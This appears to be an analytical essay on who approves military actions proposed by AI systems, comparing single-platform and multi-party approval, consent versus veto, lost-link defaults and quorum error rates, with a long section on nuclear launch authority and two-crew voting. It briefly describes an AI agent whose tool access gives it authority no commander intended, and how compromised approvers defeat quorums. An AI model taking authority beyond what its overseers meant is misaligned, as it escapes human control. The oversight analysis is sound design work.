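# Approving AI System Actions in Military Command: One Isolated Platform or Several Parties in Agreement

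## Who approves an AI system's action, and the three questions every arrangement must answer

Armed forces decide in advance who may approve an attack, a troop movement or any other military action. AI systems now propose some of these actions, and someone must still approve or refuse them. Suppose an armed drone is watching a road. Its software classifies a parked vehicle as a mobile missile launcher and proposes a strike. The drone's headquarters can exchange messages with it for only a few minutes every half-hour, and an allied headquarters with troops nearby also has a say. The vehicle may drive away, or fire, before the next contact.

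The drone is a *platform*, a single unit, including its crew and software, that can act by itself. Ships, aircraft and missile batteries are platforms too. Under *single-platform approval*, the platform's own crew or on-board rules can approve an action without anyone else's consent. Under *multi-party approval*, two or more separate parties must consent before the action goes ahead. An *approver* is any person, headquarters, state or software check whose consent counts towards approval. Many forces use both arrangements, letting a unit approve some targets alone and requiring outside consent for the rest.

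### What an approval covers

A strike involves at least three decisions, which are to identify an object, to choose it as a target and to attack it, and consent to one is not consent to the next. Under NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* (2021), staff first validate a target by checking it against the law, the commander's aims and the *rules of engagement*, the orders that state when and how a force may use its weapons. A validated target goes on a list, but nobody may attack it until the commander's approval moves it to the prioritised list, which is a formal order to attack. *Engagement authority*, the authority to order or permit an attack on a particular target, belongs to this later stage. The people who carry out the attack should still cancel it if they learn that the object is not a military one. The official US definition of rules of engagement, quoted in the *Operational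 Law Handbook* (2020) for military lawyers, also covers both starting and continuing a fight.

Approvals also differ in how many targets they cover. Under the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the directive on weapons that select their own targets, an operator can select a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not a model of tank. An operator who approves a strike on a particular launcher has therefore chosen the target, while one who approves strikes on any launcher of that type has left that choice to the software.

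Actions that harm nobody directly can need approval as well. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) gives an example in which an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks with software tools, proposes two changes. One moves a maintenance unit between support areas. The other reassigns the unit screening the main attacking force, one hour before the attack, which leaves that force exposed at its weakest moment. A tester who sorts proposals by type would file both under "unit reassignment", check one and pass the other without checking it. The example also shows that the software's access settings can give an agent authority that no commander meant it to have, because an agent can do whatever its tools permit.

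One remedy is a compulsory stop for human approval. *A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making* (2026), a design for the Brazilian armed forces, requires a human to approve any recommendation that could affect operational or weapon systems before it takes effect. The difficulty is then deciding what counts as affecting those systems. Turning the drone's camera towards the launcher looks harmless, but it can leave a patrol on the other side of the hill without a lookout.

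### Authority starts with one commander

Military authority normally starts with one commander, who passes parts of it down. The U.S. *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-0.1, Command and Control* (2025) is based on unity of command, meaning that all forces pursuing a common purpose serve under a single commander with the authority to direct them. Subordinates who adapt their tasks act on that commander's authority, and the commander remains responsible.

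NATO, for example, attaches limits on civilian harm to the authority it delegates. The North Atlantic Council, in which all member states sit, sets how much collateral damage it will permit in an operation. The Supreme Allied Commander Europe passes this allowance to the task force commander but may withhold part of it. The task force commander can then give smaller allowances to subordinates. When the expected harm from a strike exceeds a commander's allowance, the decision goes back up the chain of command.

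Multi-party approval departs from this pattern because it gives someone outside the line of command power over an action, or requires two people inside it to agree. Alliances can hardly avoid it. NATO's members, for example, keep a sovereign right to issue targeting guidance to their own forces, so no allied commander has complete authority over everyone's aircraft.

### Consent, veto and advice

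In the drone example, the allied headquarters "has a say", which could mean any of three powers. The table assumes that the drone's own headquarters has already approved the strike.

| Power of the allied headquarters | It answers "no" | It does not answer |
|---|---|---|
| Consent: the strike needs its approval | No strike | No strike |
| Veto: it can stop a strike that others have approved | No strike | The strike goes ahead |
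| Advice: the commander must hear it or may ask for it | The commander decides | The commander decides |

While the link works, consent and veto look alike, since a "no" stops the strike either way. If the link fails, the strike can still go ahead under a veto but not under a consent requirement. People who describe an arrangement as "consensus" often don't specify which of these powers each party has, and so leave out what happens when a party doesn't respond.

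NATO's targeting process combines consent, legal review and national vetoes. The North Atlantic Council must consent to the broad sets of targets that a force may attack, and a commander who wants to go outside them must ask again. Legal advisers review targets, but commanders remain responsible for the decision. A national representative can veto that nation's participation in a strike, but this does not by itself prevent another member from attacking the same target. Coalitions used to call the officer who exercises this veto a "red card holder". NATO dropped the term from the 2021 edition of its targeting doctrine but kept the veto.

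Requiring an adviser's review can be almost the same as requiring the adviser's consent. If staff may not proceed until an adviser has reviewed a target, the adviser can delay the strike by not replying, even without the right to refuse it. This may be part of why NATO members argue about who must be consulted. The United States, for instance, formally declined to accept a review by NATO's gender advisers as a requirement before validation.

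The common phrases about humans and loops describe the difference between consent and veto. With a *human in the loop*, a human must start each action. With a *human on the loop*, a human supervises and can stop actions that the system starts. The 2023 US directive makes a similar distinction. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon selects and engages targets itself, but the operator can intervene and end the attack. If the operator loses the link to the weapon, a semi-autonomous weapon has no new targets to attack, while a supervised one may continue without supervision unless its designers have planned for a lost link.

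The balance between these two forms is shifting. Bloomberg's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that US targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026, describes current practice as human in the loop and foresees systems in which AI starts actions while humans monitor them. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026) reports that President Donald Trump has ordered a new version of the 2023 directive.

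Where several parties share the power to consent, someone must also set a *quorum*, the number who have to agree. If two out of two must consent, either party can block the strike by refusing or staying silent. If two out of three must consent, no single refusal or broken radio stops it. The number also affects how often wrong strikes go ahead and right ones fail.

### When no answer arrives

A platform that can no longer exchange messages with its command has a *lost link*. Its *default on silence* then determines whether it holds, acts or passes the decision to someone else.

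A holding default need not stop every action. A 2012 Department of Defense directive, since cancelled, required that semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms not select and engage targets after losing communications unless an authorised operator had already selected them. Under such a rule, if headquarters had approved the strike on the launcher a minute before contact ended, a drone could finish the attack, but it could not attack a second launcher that appeared afterwards.

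An unanswered request can also go to a higher authority. Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, signed a memo in September 2026 on approving counter-drone equipment. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* explains that anyone who has waited 30 days for an answer must notify the secretary's front office. The memo does not change the rules for using the equipment in operations, and a drone crew cannot wait a month for an answer. Passing the drone's decision to another headquarters works only if the drone can reach that headquarters when it cannot reach its own.

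The authority for an acting default usually comes from *pre-delegation*, in which a commander gives authority in advance, under stated conditions, to someone who may later be out of contact. The U.S. Air Force calls such powers "conditions-based authorities". They are often temporary, and commanders write them into plans. *Conditions-based authority empowers Airmen* (Blice and Walker, 2025) describes an ordinary case, in which the commander of an aircraft maintenance group in Hawaii listed the decisions that maintainers could make themselves in specific conditions. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) extends pre-delegation to a machine. In its fictional mission, a commander sets the aim and the limits, and an uncrewed ground vehicle carries out the task within them, taking on a risk that would otherwise fall on a soldier.

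Approving a target early differs from delegating the decision to strike in advance. NATO's Council approves in advance a matrix of time-sensitive targets, meaning those that need quick action, and the operation's plan separately states who may order attacks on them. Telling the drone to "strike this launcher when you find it" approves a target early, while telling it to "strike what you judge to be a launcher" delegates the decision. It is hard to decide how much authority to delegate. The Air Force warns that subordinates given too little may overstep their limits, and that giving them too much may produce chaotic, uncoordinated operations.

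### The three questions

Any approval arrangement must specify who holds authority, how the parties resolve disagreement, and what happens when the platform cannot reach enough approvers for a quorum.

An answer about authority has to name who holds it, specify the targets, expected harm and period it covers, and establish whether the holder may pass it on. In the drone's case, it would also establish whether the software may approve any actions or only propose them.

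A disagreement among approvers can be settled by a vote, by a veto that nobody may override, or by someone more senior. NATO uses senior decision-makers for its most sensitive targets. The Supreme Allied Commander can approve a target, reject it or refer it to the Council, and only the authority that placed a restriction on a target can lift it. Without any such rule, whoever controls the weapon tends to decide.

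The question about missing approvers is the easiest to neglect, because it never comes up in exercises with good radios. A complete answer includes how long the platform waits before it treats silence as final, and what happens to approvals it has already received.

These questions apply equally well to missile crews, allied air forces, automated air defences and AI agents, so the answers let us compare the cases. Several of the cases involve no modern AI, but they pose the same problem, because people with partial information and unreliable communications must approve or refuse a possibly mistaken proposal in the time available. Their outcomes are also on record, while the Brazilian architecture is a design and the mission in *Meaningful Human Command* is a story. These older cases are a weaker guide to the volume of proposals, since AI can work through intelligence much faster than people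 can and may give human approvers more proposals than they can properly examine.

### Catching an error or acting too late

A second party can catch an error that the platform cannot detect. The allied headquarters might know that the supposed launcher is a crane lorry, or that its own troops are driving it. A second party also stops one person or one compromised computer from acting alone. Annett and Giordano (2025), in *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict*, would give AI more latitude in sorting sensor data and require immediate human approval for designating and engaging targets. They concede that this takes time but argue that the delay improves discernment, because only humans can judge whether expected civilian harm is proportionate. That premise may weaken as software improves, but the argument for a second party doesn't depend on it, since even an excellent judge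 makes mistakes when the evidence is bad.

The second look needs separate evidence. If the allied headquarters sees only the drone's picture with the label "launcher" attached, it will probably repeat the drone's mistake, so its approval adds little protection. This is a *shared error*, one that misleads several approvers at once because they rely on the same data or reasoning.

The opposing danger is that a platform that must wait for approval will act too late or not at all. *Distributed Judgment* (2026), from the Mitchell Institute, a US air-power research group, notes that opponents now target communications and decision-making themselves, which makes centralised command brittle. It recommends sharing information as widely as possible while spreading the authority to decide among subordinate commanders, within the limits of their superior's intent. Hegseth applies similar reasoning to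 equipment in his memo, telling commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a system. Delay matters more when the target is a launcher, which may fire in the meantime, than when it is a bridge, which will still be there tomorrow.

The Mitchell Institute's remedy has a gap, because jamming that cuts off approval can also cut off the shared information, leaving the platform to decide using only its own sensors. The Air Force generally favours keeping authority at the centre while communications are good and delegating it when they degrade. This is sensible, but it gives an enemy with a jammer some influence over which arrangement applies. If the drone holds when it loses contact, the enemy can block its action by jamming it. If it acts, the allied headquarters has no part in the decision, and a decoy beside the road has to fool only the drone.

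## How adding approvers changes the two kinds of error

An approval arrangement can fail in two ways. A *wrong approval* lets a wrong action through, such as a strike on a crane lorry that the software mistook for a launcher. A *missed action* is a right action that is lost because the approvers refuse it or consent after the launcher has driven away. Adding approvers usually makes one of these errors rarer and the other more common. The size of each change depends on how many approvers must agree, how often they answer in time, and whether they make the same mistakes.

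### Counting only the approvers who answer

Suppose the drone's commanders are choosing between two arrangements. In the first, an on-board check, separate from the software that proposes strikes, decides alone whether to approve each one. In the second, the drone sends each proposal to three remote approvers (its own headquarters, the allied headquarters and an intelligence cell) and strikes if at least two approve. Every approver, including the on-board check, wrongly approves 5% of bad actions and wrongly refuses 5% of good ones. The on-board check is always reachable, so it passes 5% of bad actions and 95% of good ones.

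A remote approver's consent counts only if the request gets out, the approver looks at it and the answer comes back before the deadline. Silence counts as no consent. If all three happen with probability *a*, and an approver who sees the request consents with probability *c*, the drone receives that approver's consent with probability *q* = *a* × *c*. If *a* is 0.9, *q* is 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045 for a bad action and 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855 for a good one.

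Two economists, Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, give the formula for a committee of *n* members that accepts a project when at least *k* of them approve. With *q* as each member's chance of approving, the chance that the committee accepts is

P = Σ C(n, j) × qʲ × (1 − q)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed from j = k to j = n

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to pick *j* members out of *n*. For two out of three this reduces to 3q²(1 − q) + q³. The first term covers the three possible pairs who consent while the third approver does not, and the second covers all three consenting.

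- Bad actions: 3 × 0.045² × 0.955 + 0.045³ = 0.0058 + 0.0001 = 0.0059, or about 0.6%.
- Good actions: 3 × 0.855² × 0.145 + 0.855³ = 0.318 + 0.625 = 0.943, or about 94%.

The remote arrangement therefore lets through roughly an eighth as many bad actions as the on-board check and loses less than one extra good action in a hundred.

Now let reachability fall to 40%. The values of *q* become 0.02 and 0.38.

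- Bad actions: 3 × 0.02² × 0.98 + 0.02³ = 0.0012, or about 0.1%.
- Good actions: 3 × 0.38² × 0.62 + 0.38³ = 0.269 + 0.055 = 0.323, or about 32%.

Wrong approvals have almost disappeared, but two-thirds of good actions are no longer approved either. Better judgement would hardly help, because the drone reaches two or more approvers only 35% of the time. Even approvers who never made a mistake would pass only 35% of good actions.

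Whether the extra caution is worthwhile depends on how many proposals are bad and how much harm each kind of error does. Suppose one proposal in ten is bad. At 90% reachability, the remote arrangement beats the on-board check if a wrong approval does more than about 1.4 times the harm of a missed action. At 40%, a wrong approval would have to do about 115 times the harm. Some strikes, such as one near a hospital, meet that standard, but many don't. Sah and Stiglitz likewise conclude, in general terms, that a committee facing a worse mix of projects should require more of its members to agree. A force could reasonably use different quorums for different targets and raise them when the enemy starts building decoys.

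### Requiring everyone, or accepting anyone

Approval rules range from requiring every approver's consent to requiring only one. *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1985; published in the *American Economic Review* in 1986) models these two extremes as ways of organising an economy. In a *hierarchy*, a lower bureau screens each project and forwards those it likes to a higher bureau, which must also approve. In a *polyarchy*, two firms screen projects separately, and a project that one firm rejects can still go to the other. Sah and Stiglitz compare the hierarchy to electrical relays in series and the polyarchy to relays in parallel.

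If each of two screens passes a project with probability *p*, a hierarchy, which needs both to approve, passes it with probability p², and a polyarchy, which needs only one, passes it with probability 2p − p². The polyarchy is therefore more likely to pass any project, good or bad, by 2p(1 − p). With two approvers who always answer and err 5% of the time, the hierarchy passes 0.25% of bad actions and 90.25% of good ones, while the polyarchy passes 9.75% and 99.75%. A hierarchy suits decisions where wrong approvals are the main danger, and a polyarchy suits those where missed actions are.

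The same comparison for the drone, with three remote approvers, gives these figures:

| Rule | Bad passed, 90% reachable | Good passed, 90% reachable | Bad passed, 40% reachable | Good passed, 40% reachable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-board check alone | 5% | 95% | 5% | 95% |
| Any one of three remote approvers | 12.9% | 99.7% | 5.9% | 76.2% |
| Two of three | 0.6% | 94.3% | 0.1% | 32.3% |
| All three | 0.01% | 62.5% | under 0.001% | 5.5% |

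When links are poor, accepting approval from any one of several remote approvers causes more of both kinds of error than the on-board check. It passes more bad actions because each extra approver might mistakenly say yes, and fewer good ones because sometimes nobody answers.

A force can also end up with the any-one rule by accident. If a drone crew or an AI agent may take a refused proposal to another approver, the arrangement works as a polyarchy, even if the written procedure requires approval from a single headquarters. To prevent this, the record of a refusal has to stay with the proposal so that any later approver sees it.

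### Waiting for the slowest approver needed

Whether an approver can be reached in time depends on the deadline as well as the radio link. An approver who answers 40% of requests within five minutes may answer 90% within half an hour, so the two halves of the table could describe the same three people on the same day, with five minutes to decide on a launcher and half an hour to decide on a bridge.

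When the drone asks all three approvers at once, its wait depends on how many must consent. Suppose all three consent, after two, six and fifteen minutes. The drone could strike after two minutes if it needed one consent, after six if it needed two, and after fifteen if it needed all three. Under a two-of-three rule, cutting the first approver's time from two minutes to one gains nothing, because the drone must still wait for the second consent. Adding a fourth approver while still requiring two consents can shorten the wait but never lengthen it, as long as the drone asks everyone at once.

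Asking approvers in sequence takes longer because their times add up. In the same example, a chain of command in which each level must approve a request before passing it up would take 23 minutes. Sah and Stiglitz note that a hierarchy has the longest delays for this reason, although it takes less effort overall because the upper levels never see what the lower ones reject. For a headquarters handling many AI-generated proposals, the saved effort may matter as much as the delay.

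### When approvers make the same mistake

These figures all assume that one approver's mistake does not make another's more likely. The best-known result about group judgement rests on the same assumption. In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet showed that if voters choose between two options by majority, and each is independently right with the same probability above one half, the group's chance of being right rises toward certainty as the group grows. For the drone at 90% reachability, moving from two of three approvers to three of five cuts wrong approvals from 0.6% to under 0.1%.

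Poor links break Condorcet's condition that each voter be right more than half the time. At 40% reachability, an approver returns the right answer to a good action only 38% of the time. Moving from two of three approvers to three of five then lowers the share of good actions that pass from 32% to 28%. Requiring two of five instead passes 63% of good actions and 0.4% of bad ones. A force that expects bad communications should add approvers without raising the quorum in proportion.

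Independence among approvers is harder to secure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) warns against assuming that voters are independent because they don't influence one another. A secret ballot stops voters from copying each other, but they may still have heard the same lying witness. Military approvers share sensor feeds, maps and training. Missile batteries that exchange radar tracks, as US Patriot units do, can also share a false track.

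Suppose each approver's error rate is still 5%, but on 3% of bad actions something misleads all three at once, such as a good decoy. On the other 97%, they err independently at a lower rate *e*. For the overall rate to stay at 5%, 0.03 + 0.97*e* must equal 0.05, so *e* is about 0.0206. At 90% reachability, the calculation has two parts.

- All three misled: the bad action passes whenever at least two are reachable, which has probability 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 + 0.9³ = 0.972. This contributes 0.03 × 0.972 = 0.0292.
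- Independent errors: *q* is 0.9 × 0.0206 = 0.0186, and the two-of-three formula gives 0.0010. This contributes 0.97 × 0.0010 = 0.0010.

In total, about 3% of bad actions now pass, up from 0.6%. The two-of-three rule has lost more than half of its advantage over the on-board check, even though no approver has become less accurate. If the approvers also wrongly refuse 3% of good actions together, the harm ratio at which the remote arrangement becomes the better choice rises from 1.4 to about 8.

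Adding approvers barely reduces the share of bad actions that get approved. Requiring approval from three of five approvers still lets through 2.98% of them. Requiring approval from all members of a group of three lowers the figure to 2.2%, but only because one of the three is often out of contact. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a version of the theorem that allows for misleading evidence, in which the group's reliability levels off below certainty as the group grows.

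The 3% is an assumption, and there is little evidence on its real size. It corresponds to a correlation of 0.59 between two approvers' errors, where 0 means their errors are unrelated and 1 means they always err together. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared three AI models on 568 forecasting questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77, against 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. If three approvers had the AI models' correlation, the two-of-three rule would pass about 3.8% of bad actions. With a correlation of 0.2, which is within the human forecasters' range, it would pass about 1.4%. These estimates are rough because a forecast is a probability and an approval is a yes or no. The models, which include GPT-4o, are also now old.

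Newer models may not be more independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models share more errors, as do models with the same developer or underlying architecture. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of fifteen models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5% correctly. At least one of the fifteen had the right answer 98.4% of the time, but the majority vote did not always select it. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. That figure matters less here than how often approvers are wrong together, because a yes-or-no approval has only one wrong answer.

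How often two models make the same mistake can depend heavily on which models are chosen. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) measured this on a hard science test, and its scores for four pairs of models ranged from 0.021 to 0.465. A force that wants software approvers could test candidate pairs this way before counting them as two separate approvers, preferably on its own targeting data, since models that rarely share mistakes about science may still share them about camouflaged vehicles.

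### Approvers who check less

The formula also treats each approver's error rate as fixed, but people may check less carefully when they know someone else is checking. Cymek (2024), in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, notes that if one inspector finds 70% of defects, two independent inspectors would find 91% and three would find 97.3%. She then had people search images for rare targets, alone or in pairs. When the second inspector could not see the first one's marks, neither reduced their effort. When the marks were visible, second inspectors spent significantly less time searching. In both experiments, pairs still found more targets than people working alone, but the gain was smaller than the calculation for independent inspectors suggests.

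A machine that is usually right can have a similar effect. In *Lean back or lean in?*, Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) asked 42 students to look for faults on circuit boards, either alone or after a robot had marked the faults it found. The robot made no mistakes in the first three rounds, then missed five faults in the fourth. People working alone found an average of 4.2 of those five, compared with 3.3 for people working after the robot. Both groups uncovered almost the whole of each board without hurrying, so a supervisor watching the screen would have seen no difference. An officer who approves AI-proposed targets after a long run of correct ones is in much the same position.

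An accident over Iraq in 1994 shows how a second check can disappear. The lead pilot of a pair of US F-15 fighters mistook two US Army Black Hawk helicopters for Iraqi Hinds. According to *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997), a review by GAO, the US Congress's investigative agency, his wingman had been unable to identify the helicopters but did not say so when the lead pilot asked. An approver with no opinion thus counted as a yes, and the two pilots shot down both helicopters, killing all 26 people aboard. The crew of a radar aircraft had independent evidence, because they knew that Black Hawks were in the area, but they didn't tell the pilots. The pilots' orders also required them to contact an officer aboard that aircraft who had the authority to stop the attack, and they did not. Operation officials told GAO that the helicopters posed no threat and that there was no reason to hurry.

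Such effects can, in principle, make extra checks harmful. Scott Sagan argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* that adding guards at nuclear sites after the September 2001 attacks could reduce security. He identified three causes: a single failure that defeats several safeguards, guards who leave the work to others, and managers who take more risks because they trust the backup. Ghaffarzadegan's simulation in *How a System Backfires* (2008) supported two of the three. Bunn replied in *Thinking about how many guards will do the job* that the argument shows only that planners must think carefully about numbers, not that more guards would bring no substantial benefit. Cymek's results for pairs fit Bunn's view better than Sagan's, at least for visual searches in a laboratory.

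### Unequal approvers and enemies

The approvers in the example are equally good, but real approvers vary in skill. If two of the three are replaced with approvers who err 30% of the time, and everyone is always reachable, the two-of-three rule passes 11% of bad actions. That is more than twice as many as the one good approver would pass alone, because the weaker pair can outvote the better judge. This may also explain part of the legal benchmark's result, since its fifteen models differed in skill. One remedy is to require the best-informed approver's consent, but then the action cannot go ahead when that approver does not respond.

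Enemies are a more serious omission, because they don't act at random. Under a *k*-out-of-*n* rule, an enemy must control *k* approvers to force an action through, or silence *n* − *k* + 1 to block one. For two out of three, both numbers are two. If any one approver's consent is enough, controlling one approver is enough to force an action through. Controlling fewer than *k* approvers still helps the enemy. If one of the three remote approvers is compromised and always approves, a bad action needs only one more consent, and the share of bad actions that pass at 90% reachability rises from 0.6% to 8.8%. A compromised on-board check would pass every bad action. Tolerating software approvers that send different answers to different recipients requires even larger quorums.

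An enemy who can build a convincing decoy can fool the approvers without compromising any of them. The 3% in the shared-error calculation would then depend on how often the enemy used decoys and how well they worked, and a peacetime test of the approvers would probably underestimate it.

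## Nuclear launch crews: votes between missile sites, and submarines out of contact

The United States uses both kinds of approval for nuclear weapons, one after the other. The president decides whether to use them, without needing anyone else's consent. At least four people must then act together before a missile leaves its silo or submarine. The two-key rule therefore guards against a launch that nobody ordered, but not against one that the president should not have ordered.

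### The order

The rule that only the president can order the use of nuclear weapons began as a restraint on the armed forces. On 10 August 1945, the day after the bombing of Nagasaki, the Army chief of staff, George Marshall, wrote on a memo about the next bomb that nobody was to release it over Japan without the president's express authority. Until then, President Harry Truman had mostly let existing plans run their course, according to Knight-Boyle's *All the King's Weapons* (2025). In the summer of 1948, Truman said he did not want "some dashing lieutenant colonel" to decide when to drop an atomic bomb, and the National Security Council put the rule in writing that year.

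The usual justification today is speed. Blair (2020), in *Loose cannons*, gives the timetable for a Russian attack with land-based missiles, a drill he practised as a US launch officer in the 1970s. Satellites detect the launch within a minute. Officers alert the president between the fourth and ninth minutes, and the briefing takes about a minute. The president then has roughly six minutes to choose, because the order must go out by about the twentieth minute and the first warheads land from the twenty-seventh. Submarine-launched missiles would arrive in half the time.

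A military aide follows the president everywhere with a case of prepared strike options. To order a strike, the president reads out a code from a card, which proves the president's identity but does not unlock the weapons. The Pentagon's command centre then sends the order to the crews as an encrypted message of about 150 characters.

Officials disagree about whether the order must pass through the secretary of defence. *The Finger on the Button* (Lewis and Tertrais, 2019) cites testimony that it must and former officials who insist that the president can bypass the secretary. The secretary has no veto in either account. General Robert Kehler, a former head of Strategic Command, the headquarters for US nuclear forces, told Knight-Boyle that officers who received an unexpected order would ask questions, call in advisers and refuse if the order was illegal. That is some protection in peacetime,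 but Greg Weaver, a former Joint Staff official, worries more about an erratic president in a war, when it is much easier to argue that a strike is lawful.

Senior officials have twice tried to make themselves second approvers of a nuclear launch. In 1974 Defence Secretary James Schlesinger told commanders to check with him or Secretary of State Henry Kissinger if President Richard Nixon ordered a launch. In January 2021 General Mark Milley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, asked officers to call him if a nuclear order came. In either case, nobody in the chain of command was legally required to wait for an answer.

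### Other nuclear states

Several governments involve more people in the launch order, but secrecy makes it hard to tell which of those people could stop it. The table follows Lewis and Tertrais.

| Country | Who gives the order | Who else reportedly takes part | If the leader is dead or out of reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | President | Advisers, if the president wants them | Legal successors, starting with the vice president |
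| Russia | President | Defence minister and chief of the General Staff | Prime minister becomes acting president |
| United Kingdom | Prime minister | One military and one civilian official, who authenticate the order | Up to three secretly chosen deputies, then written letters |
| France | President | President's chief military aide, who enters a second code | President of the Senate, plus secret arrangements |
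| China | Central Military Commission | Possibly the Politburo's Standing Committee | No known procedure |

Russia may come closest to requiring several people's consent. In the late Soviet system, by Blair's account, the president and the defence minister sent separate codes, and the chief of the General Staff combined them with a third. If that still holds, any of the three can block a launch by doing nothing. Lewis and Tertrais leave the matter open. They think the decision to launch in China would probably be Xi Jinping's alone, since he is the only civilian on the Central Military Commission. India's government announced in 2003 that only a political council chaired by the prime minister may authorise nuclear use. This makes the decision formally collective, but leaves unclear how the council would settle a disagreement.

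Many procedures that look like shared consent only authenticate the order. The French general who enters a second code confirms that the order came from the president, and has no recognised right to refuse a genuine order. He could still delay it by not entering the code.

### Adding a second official

In a poll by the Chicago Council on Global Affairs and the Carnegie Corporation, 61% of Americans were uncomfortable with the president's sole authority to order a nuclear strike. Reformers have proposed several ways to require approval from others. A bill that Senator Ed Markey and Representative Ted Lieu reintroduced in January 2025 would require Congress to approve any first use of nuclear weapons. Representative Scott Peters proposed in May 2025 that the defence secretary certify to Congress that a first-strike order is valid and legal. The scholars Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman would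 have the defence secretary confirm that the order is genuine and the attorney general confirm that it is lawful, except under enemy attack. The broadest of these proposals, by Lisbeth Gronlund, David Wright and Steve Fetter, would require the president and the next two people in the line of succession to agree on any use, including retaliation.

The case for such a rule rests on more than the risk of a president going mad. Wellerstein (2019), in *NC3 Decision Making*, finds the image of a mad president misleading and also worries about a bad decision in a crisis, perhaps encouraged by bellicose advisers, that others might think poor but still feel bound to carry out. He adds that relying on generals to refuse gives the military a veto, although the president was originally given the power to keep it under civilian control. Requiring two civilians to agree would preserve that control. Time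 is less of an obstacle than the missile timetable suggests. A central point of the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Whose Finger Is on the Button?* (2017) is that most situations in which a president might consider nuclear use would leave time for several decision-makers.

Knight-Boyle's main objection is that the second official might be dead, out of reach or opposed when an attack is on its way. An enemy might hope to prevent retaliation by killing one approver. If the president needs two other people and each independently has a 90% chance of joining the call in time, both will be there only 81% of the time, so nearly one order in five would stall even if everyone agreed. Blair notes that senior officials do sometimes fail to join in time, in both exercises and real events. Knight-Boyle also doubts that a defence secretary appointed by the president would be much of a check, and sees a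 constitutional problem in giving an unelected official a veto.

Gronlund, Wright and Fetter propose that the decision revert to the president alone if the command centre cannot reach the other approvers. Wellerstein suggests a similar fallback, which would remove most of the benefit of killing an approver. The fallback needs a time limit that the president does not control. Otherwise, the president could bypass the check by declaring the vice president unreachable.

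The objection that extra approvals take too long is strong for retaliation but weak for first use, because the United States chooses when to strike first. Blair wants senior legislators, the defence secretary and the attorney general to approve any first strike, but doubts that extra approvers would help a president who is deciding whether to launch before incoming warheads land. They would have the same few minutes and the same warning data. If the rule covered only first use, first use would be hard to define, since a president who expects an attack within the hour will say that striking now is not striking first. Knight-Boyle concludes that sole presidential authority may be the best available system and that only abolishing the weapons would remove its risks. Her case is much weaker for first use than for retaliation, because blocking a first strike would leave the forces for retaliation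 intact.

### Two votes out of five

Once the message reaches the missile fields, nobody reconsiders the merits of the order. Each squadron of Minuteman IIIs, the US land-based nuclear missile, has 50 missiles and five underground launch control centres, with two officers on duty in each. Both officers compare the codes in the message with codes from a locked safe. They then enter the strike plan number, unlock the missiles with a code from the message, and turn their keys together at the appointed time. In the older Minuteman II centres, the key switches were 12 feet apart so that one person could not turn both.

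Turning the keys sends a "launch vote" to the missiles, which need votes from two separate crews to launch. "One crew can't launch by themselves," a codes officer told Wiese in *The myth of the big red button*, an article from the missile wing in Wyoming.

The quorum is therefore two out of five centres. A conspiracy needs two centres, or four officers, and valid unlock codes. Four of the five centres must stay silent to block a launch. Knight-Boyle points out that the missiles could still launch if six of the ten officers refused. If each centre had an even chance of surviving and answering, at least two votes would arrive 81% of the time, compared with 3% for a rule that required all five. Those figures assume that the centres fail independently, but an enemy attacking the squadron would try to destroy all of them at once.

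A crew can also try to stop a launch, but other centres can override it. One centre alone can thus neither launch missiles nor veto a launch. Denying a crew a veto makes sense because officers in a bunker cannot tell why the president gave the order or whether an attack is under way, so their refusal is weak evidence about whether the order is right. It would be a strange way to treat an approver whose judgement mattered. If the centres are lost or their crews compromised, a crew aboard a command aircraft can launch the missiles by radio.

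The second vote protects well against a rogue crew but poorly against a bad message, because every crew checks the same message. Blair knows of an exercise in which Strategic Command mistakenly retransmitted a practice launch order as a real one. If such a message carried valid codes, having five crews check it would be no safer than having one crew check it. The codes may once have been a weaker barrier than they are now. Blair (2015) maintains that before 1977 crews had to set their unlock panels to eight zeros, a code they all knew. The Air Force told Congress that nobody had ever used such a code to enable or launch a Minuteman.

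### If only one site survives

Official descriptions give no rule for what happens when only one launch centre is left, and public sources do not settle the question. The National Park Service's *Countdown to Doomsday*, about a former Minuteman site in South Dakota, says the second vote comes from another launch centre or an airborne command centre. The National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Launching Missiles* likewise says an outside authority must concur. Both describe an older system. For the Minuteman III, a 2016 photograph caption in the U.S. Air Force's *Mighty Ninety demonstrates weapon system reliability* also says that two different votes enable a launch.

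Lewis and Tertrais, however, add in a footnote, citing a 2008 letter by Blair, that one centre can launch up to 50 missiles in some circumstances. The two accounts may describe different periods, or the official one may leave out an exception. The difference determines whether a lone surviving crew waits or launches. A rule that lets one crew launch after the others fall silent keeps the force usable after an attack, but anyone who could make the other crews appear silent could reduce the quorum to one.

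### Submarines

A missile submarine has no neighbouring site to vote with. On US submarines, the captain and the executive officer, the second in command, open a safe together to get the firing key, and four officers take part in the launch. On British submarines, two officers authenticate the message, and the captain and executive officer retrieve the codes and the firing trigger.

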